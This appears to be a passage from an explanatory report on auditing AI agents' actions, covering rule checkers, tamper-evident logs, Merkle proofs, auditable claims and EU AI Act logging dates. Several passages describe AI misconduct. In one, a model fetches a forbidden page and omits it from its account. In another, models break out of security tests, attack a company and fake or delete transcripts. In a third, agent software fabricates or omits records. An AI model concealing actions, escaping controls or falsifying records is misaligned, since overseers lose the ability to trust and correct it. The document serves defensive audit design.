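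In a medical example from *Environment Steering* (2026), a user asks for a summary of Jane Smith's recent visit, and a model writes two rules for the agent's final answer. One rule checks the answer against a blacklist, and the other forbids references to other patients. The paper acknowledges that its generated rules may be too strict or miss cases.

Some firms will want to call a classifier inside an otherwise fixed rule, as FORGE allows, for example

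allow = staff(recipient) OR (vendor(recipient) AND NOT identifying(text))

where a model decides whether the text is identifying. The firm can still prove something useful by replacing the model's answer with an unknown value that may be true or false. The solver can then show that email goes only to staff and approved vendors, whatever the classifier decides. A mistake can reveal the rival to a vendor, but it can't send the email to a stranger.

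To keep such decisions repeatable, the program has to record the classifier's answer as a fact, along with the classifier's version. Otherwise an update could change the verdict on an identical email, and nobody could reproduce the original decision.

The classifier will also raise false alarms. Suppose 20 of 10,000 emails identify a rival, and the classifier catches 95% of those but flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will stop 19 real leaks, miss one, and block about 100 harmless emails. Staff who find that about five in six blocked emails are harmless may start approving all of them.

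For routine messages, the firm can avoid the classifier by removing the free text. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* mentions fixed response templates. A template for requesting a better price could have blanks only for the part number, quantity and target price. Code can check each value, and should also round the price, since the vendor may recognise a rival's exact figure.

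## Audit trails

Suppose the vendor's next offer is €48,000, exactly the highest price the firm would pay. The purchasing manager wants to know whether an agent leaked the price notes. The session ended weeks ago, so finding out depends on what the firm's systems recorded at the time.

### What a record needs

For Dana's summary, a useful record would contain these fields:

| Field | Entry | What it helps establish |
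|---|---|---|
| Shared identifier | tx-501 | Which entries in other logs concern this email |
| Action and arguments | `send_email`, Dana's address, the text | What the agent tried to do |
| Identity | document-agent, for Dana | Who acted, and for whom |
| Grant | g-88 | Which permission covered the action |
| Policy version | Email rules, version 12 | Which rules applied that day |
| Decision | Allowed | What the checker decided |
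| Result | Accepted by the mail server at 10:03 | Whether the email left |

The shared identifier lets an investigator match the agent program's entry with those of the mail server and the authorization server. Without it, the investigator may be unable to tell apart two emails sent to the same person in the same minute.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that adds to the audit trail the documents the agent had read, the versions of its code and tools, and any agent that delegated the work. It also records the action the model proposed separately from the one the program carried out, since the two can differ, for example when the program expands a mailing list into individual addresses.

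Separate fields make an audit log easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, a text search for policy checks in an ordinary log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant. A query on the corresponding field returned only that entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted the incident and wrote the queries themselves, so a real investigation would probably be harder.

According to Zhao, the auditing section of the IETF working group's draft on agent identity requires tamper-evident records and lists seven minimum fields, which include the requested action but not arguments such as an email's recipient. Under that minimum, emails to two different people could leave records that differ only in the time. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record tied to the exact bytes of the request, which would close this gap.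 It is an individual's draft from May, and nobody is required to follow it.

### The model's own account

If the manager asks the agent what it did, an answer like "I emailed only Dana" is only text from the model, not evidence of what the mail server sent. The answer may leave things out, as when Opus 5 fetched a forbidden web page and didn't tell the user. The vendor's planted sentence can also influence the answer if it is still in the conversation.

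Agents may also interfere with the records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of internal security tests and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls. Records that an agent can write to are therefore weak evidence.

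Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of their recorder because it varies between models and versions, it may contain private information, and some providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it. But reasoning can help an investigator. Anthropic found Opus 5's excuse for breaking the rule in the model's reasoning. A firm that keeps the reasoning should store it separately, as text the model wrote, and rely on other records to establish what happened.

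### Replaying a decision

A deterministic checker gives the same verdict on the same inputs, so an auditor can rerun an old decision if the firm kept those inputs. In an example from Fatmi, the record of a proposed email contains a hash of the action, the policy version, a hash of the relevant state and the verdict, "defer". Replaying the decision with the same three inputs gives "defer" again, but replaying it with a stricter policy or a changed state gives "deny".

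To recheck a past decision, an auditor needs the policy, the directory entry and the version of the checker used at the time, so the firm has to store all three. The hashes only confirm that the auditor has the right policy and directory entry. Suppose the agent emailed Lee in March, before the directory listed Lee as a contractor. An auditor who used today's directory would find that the checker refuses that email, and would wrongly conclude that the checker had failed in March.

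Replay also lets the firm try a new rule on last month's tool calls and list the verdicts that would change. This works only up to the first changed verdict in each session, because if the new rule had blocked a call, the agent might have done something else afterward.

The firm can't replay the model in this way, because the model may sample a different reply and the provider may have updated or withdrawn it. Kodathala archived the requests and responses from tests of 15 models so that others could inspect the runs even though nobody could repeat them exactly. For Dana's email, the firm should store the tool call as the model wrote it, because asking the model again wouldn't prove what it originally wrote.

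### A chain of three entries

Somebody who wants to hide a leak may edit the log afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Let *e*ᵢ be the *i*th entry and H a cryptographic hash function, for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output. Starting from a fixed value *h*₀, the program computes

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

and stores *h*ᵢ beside the entry. Each hash therefore depends on every entry so far.

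Suppose the log has three entries, and somebody changes the middle one to "Agent reads the delivery schedule". The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original event | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | Agent reads the offer | 4f1c | 4f1c |
| *e*₂ | Agent reads the price notes | a27b | 91e0 |
| *e*₃ | Agent sends an email | c803 | 6d35 |

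An auditor who recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch at *e*₂. If the culprit also replaces the stored a27b with 91e0, the mismatch moves to *e*₃. If the culprit replaces c803 with 6d35 as well, the auditor finds no mismatch.

Tampering at the end of the chain can go undetected even without a full rewrite. If somebody deletes *e*₃ and its hash, the first two entries still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a chain in which each entry stores only the hash of the one before it. In a log of 10,000 events, they could detect edits and deletions at nine of ten positions, but not at the last entry, because no later entry stored its hash.

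### A checkpoint that someone else holds

Anyone who can write to the whole log, usually including the firm that operates the agent, can recompute every hash in it. Giving the latest hash to somebody outside the firm's control makes a rewrite detectable. If the firm's auditor received c803 on the evening of the email, a rewritten chain that ends in 6d35 won't match it. The hash contains nothing readable, so the auditor can hold this checkpoint without seeing the log.

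A checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when the firm sent it. If the firm sends one each evening, somebody can rewrite the afternoon's entries before it is sent. After an attacker takes over the logging computer, new entries may be false from the start, and later checkpoints will preserve them.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) analyses logs whose operator nobody trusts. Such an operator can keep two versions of the log and show one to the auditor and the other to the vendor. Each version passes verification on its own. To catch this, the people who hold checkpoints have to compare them, or the operator has to publish them where everyone gets the same ones. Someone also has to audit the checkpoints, because an operator who knows that nobody will audit one can tamper with the entries it covers. Crosby and Wallach assume at least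 one auditor who can't be corrupted.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They estimate that recording 100,000 events, with one checkpoint for every 100, would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computing effort but assumed the prices. The 200 employees' agents from the earlier example, which take 2,000 actions a day in total, would produce that many events in 50 working days. They would send a checkpoint about every 24 minutes during an eight-hour day.

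A blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral record-keeper. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that storage that prevents overwriting is enough for internal audits, and that a time-stamping service or shared log may be simpler for partners who can agree on one. They didn't test these alternatives against their own system. A firm could start by emailing its auditor a hash of its log every evening.

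### A tree of eight events

To prove from a hash chain that one entry belongs to a log, the firm has to supply the later entries too, so that the auditor can recompute the chain up to the checkpoint. This is slow for a long log, and it shows the auditor entries that have nothing to do with the question. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by hashing the entries in pairs:

```
                    R
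            /               \
          P                   Q
       /     \             /     \
     A         B         C         D
    / \       / \       / \       / \
   1   2     3   4     5   6     7   8
```

The numbers stand for the hashes of eight events. *A* is the hash of 1 and 2 together, *P* is the hash of *A* and *B*, and so on up to the root *R*, which serves as the checkpoint. To prove that event 3 is in the log, the firm supplies the event and three hashes: 4, *A* and *Q*. The auditor then

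1. hashes the event to get 3
2. combines 3 with 4 to get *B*
3. combines *A* with *B* to get *P*
4. combines *P* with *Q*, and compares the result with *R*.

If the event had been different, the result would not match. The auditor learns nothing readable about the other seven events.

An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level below the root, so for *n* events it needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ hashes, or three for eight events. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) implements these proofs in a log of agents' actions. At 10,000 entries, the proofs measured 448 bytes, or 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a 3 KB proof, whereas a hash chain might have needed 800 MB.

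The tree can also prove that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor received *P* when the log had four events, and now receives *R*. The firm supplies *Q*, and the auditor checks that *P* and *Q* together give *R*. If they do, the first four events must be unchanged.

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) applies nearly the same tree to the certificates that prove a website's identity to a browser. It prefixes events and inner nodes with different markers before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off an inner node as an event. Public logs let a website's owner notice a certificate that somebody else obtained in the site's name. Laurie and colleagues intended browsers to eventually refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, which would give issuers a strong reason to log them all.

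### What recording costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the program had to close a batch and sign a checkpoint, which it could do in the background. These delays are negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply.

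Most of the events were synthetic, and all the tests ran on one computer. A check on 38 events from real coding agents gave lower times but the same pattern. Real emails and documents would take up far more space than the test events, so storing them and controlling who can read them will probably cost a firm more than hashing.

### An intact log can have gaps

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if it records every relevant event. Hash chains, signatures and Merkle trees protect only integrity. If an agent's script emails the price notes without going through the logging program, the log remains valid but doesn't record the email. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder isn't designed to ensure completeness.

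Zhao cites an experiment that demonstrates the difference. For *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified the coding agent aider to keep a hash chain over its own record and to write falsehoods in that record. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed hash-chain verification.

Dai and colleagues also kept a ledger outside the agent's software. A proxy between the software and the model logged every request and reply, and other code logged each process the agent started and each file it changed. They compared this ledger with the record, counting anything missing from the record as an omission and anything found only in the record as a fabrication. The comparison exposed all 28 falsehoods.

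The chain was bound to fail this test, because it computes hashes over whatever the software writes, true or false. The ledger's perfect score is also less impressive than it sounds, since the researchers knew what they had falsified. They ran harder tests in which they altered copies of records from several coding agents:

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
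| New records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 after more exemptions |
| New records, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The exemptions cover text that an agent's software itself may legitimately write. Dai and colleagues added some of them for the five-format test after reading the records, so that test's count of one false alarm is too favourable. The other test doesn't have this problem.

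The ledger also revealed gaps that nobody had introduced deliberately. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the software rejected the reply, requested a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and one similar fault, records from 19 of 28 runs looked complete but lacked tool calls the model had made.

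Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues gave three models 115 altered records and the 115 originals. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals as altered. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview flagged 85% of the altered records and 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote among three, flagged 37% and 10%. The alterations were deliberately subtle, as a competent forger's would be.

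A ledger can also miss some falsifications. When Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and asked it to add undetectable fabrications, text it made up never got through, but repeating a genuine sentence from the record got through all 35 times. A one-line fix stopped this in a second round of 50 attempts. In another test, the agent's software reported a failed test as passed to both the model and the record. The log of model traffic contained the same false result, and only the log of processes, which included the test's exit code, showed that the test had failed. The tests covered five coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the comparison works for an office agent.

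Dana's firm already has several outside records, including the mail server's log of what it delivers and the file store's log of who opened the price notes. A draft submitted to the IETF calls for records of agents' actions that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation and in which omissions can be detected. Following the example of website certificates, the firm could also have the mail server refuse any agent's email that isn't in the log, so that the log would be complete at least for delivered email.

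### "A person approves every external email"

Firms make claims about their agents to customers and regulators, and somebody may later want to check those claims. Zhao examines one example, "a person approves every external email", for a firm with a document agent. The records in the example are invented for teaching, and no agent ran.

As it stands, nobody can check the claim, because it doesn't specify a period or what counts as approval. Zhao calls a claim auditable once it fixes four things in advance:

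- **Policy and version:** version 3 of the approval rule described earlier, which requires a person's prior grant for the exact recipient and attachment.
- **Scope:** emails with attachments that the agent sent to external addresses in March 2026.
- **Records and their writers:** the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. Different teams supply them.
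- **Decision rule:** the claim is contradicted if the records establish one violation. It is supported if they cover every email in scope and each one complies. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, so an agent could email the vendor "we can pay €48,000" without affecting the verdict.

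| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| The configuration includes an approval step | Undecidable, because a configuration doesn't show what happened |
| Email tx-19: all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server recorded the approval beforehand | This email complies |
| Email tx-23: somebody clicked "confirm" in the chat window, the gateway delivered the email, and the complete grant log has no grant for it | Violation, so the claim is contradicted |
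| Email tx-31: the agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| The gateway lists four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists three | Undecidable for the extra email |

Email tx-23 is conclusive on its own, but only because the grant log is complete. For tx-31, a grant may have existed in the lost hour, so an auditor who reported a violation could be wrong. The auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the extra email, because people and the agent may share the account, but could tell if the gateway recorded which program sent each email.

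To support the claim, an auditor would have to match every delivery in a complete gateway log to a valid grant. If tx-19 were the only external email with an attachment in March, matching it to a valid grant would be enough. Even with a valid grant, the approver may not have read the email.

### When no verdict is possible

Zhao also proves that some records can never support such a claim, however closely an auditor studies them. The proof relies on these assumptions:

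- The team that runs the agent writes the agent's log. It may leave out actions but never invents them.
- Independent writers, such as the team that runs the mail gateway, accurately record what passes through their systems. The agent's team can't change their records.
- When an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, it came from the account's holder.

A sound rule returns "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if it is false. The argument then compares two possible versions of March:

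1. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with valid grants, and its log lists both.
2. In the other, the agent also sent a third email without a grant, and its team left that email out of the log.
3. An auditor who has only the agent's log receives identical records in both cases, and so must reach the same verdict.
4. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't. Only "undecidable" is safe.

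Suppose two possible histories give an auditor the same records, but a claim is true in one history and false in the other. Every sound rule for deciding the claim must then return "undecidable" on those records.

Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints can't show that an email is missing from the agent's log, because the log has the same entries in both versions of March and passes verification in both. The gateway's log can, because it contains the third email in only one version. Approvals have the same problem if only the agent's program recorded the click, since the records could be the same even if nobody clicked.

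The assumption that the team never invents actions is unrealistic, since Dai and colleagues made an agent's software invent them. Without this assumption, more histories are possible, so a claim that the records couldn't support is still unsupported. But dropping the assumption weakens the finding that one violation is enough to contradict a claim, because a violation that appears only in the agent's log could be false. Email tx-23 is safer evidence because the gateway recorded it too.

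The other assumptions matter more to a firm. A thief who uses Dana's open session leaves a record that looks like Dana's approval. In Zhao's example, the "independent" teams all work for the same firm, which may satisfy its management but not a vendor who suspects the whole firm.

Soundness is also a stricter standard than auditors normally apply, since they check samples and accept a small chance of error. Zhao's argument leaves this approach aside. An auditor who matched 200 randomly chosen emails to valid grants would have good reason to believe that nearly all the others had grants too. But the sample has to come from the gateway's log, because the agent's team could have left emails out of its own log.

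### Keeping records and deleting them

A log detailed enough to investigate the leak is itself a risk. It contains the text of the agent's emails, and perhaps a copy of the price notes, so anyone who can read it can learn the firm's top price without opening the purchasing folder. It also contains personal information about Dana, Sam and the vendor's staff. The firm may have to delete that information on request or after a set time, but deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain.

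Kodathala's gateway separates the contents from the hash chain, so it can delete them without breaking the chain. It encrypts the messages and arguments, and computes its hashes over short digests and decisions. After the retention period, it clears the encrypted contents, keeps the entry and records the deletion in the chain. An auditor can still verify the chain and establish, for example, that the gateway allowed an email at 10:03, but not what the email contained.

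Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so a firm can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. But the program calculates these keys from a key for the whole batch, so if the firm deletes only one event's key, anyone with the batch key can calculate it again. To erase an event, the firm has to re-encrypt any other events in the batch that it wants to keep, then destroy the batch key. It also has to replace the master secret from which the program calculates every batch key, or it could still recover the event.

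The remaining hash can also reveal the deleted text. If it covers only the text "The most we can pay is €48,000", an employee can hash the same sentence with different prices until one matches. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, provided the firm deletes that value along with the text.

According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, whether this kind of erasure satisfies European privacy law depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily somebody could link the remaining data to a person. The time of an email and the names of its sender and recipient may reveal a lot. Crosby and Wallach describe a way to remove whole entries. Their tree carries extra labels, so an operator can delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others.

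Once the firm has erased an email's text, it can no longer replay decisions that depended on it. The firm could also record less. Brömme recommends checkpointing risky events, such as approvals and data transfers, immediately, while keeping routine messages locally and checkpointing them in batches. Not recording routine events would save more space and protect more privacy, but an auditor could then learn nothing from a missing entry. For the outside record, Zhao suggests keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs. For example, the mail gateway could store an attachment's hash instead of the attachment.

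### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording ..." throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the logs to be kept for at least six months, according to Zhang. Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection, and Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A system could therefore comply without recording enough for an auditor to determine whether a person approved every email.

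These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, amended the Act. The law firm Cooley gives July 27 as the date the amendment entered into force. Another firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, sets out the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
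|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems built into products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, section A | August 2, 2028 |

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on how it is used. Dana's purchasing agent probably doesn't count, but the same software could if the firm used it to screen job applicants. The technical standards that would add detail are unfinished. In September 2026, an international standard on logging by AI systems was a final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval.
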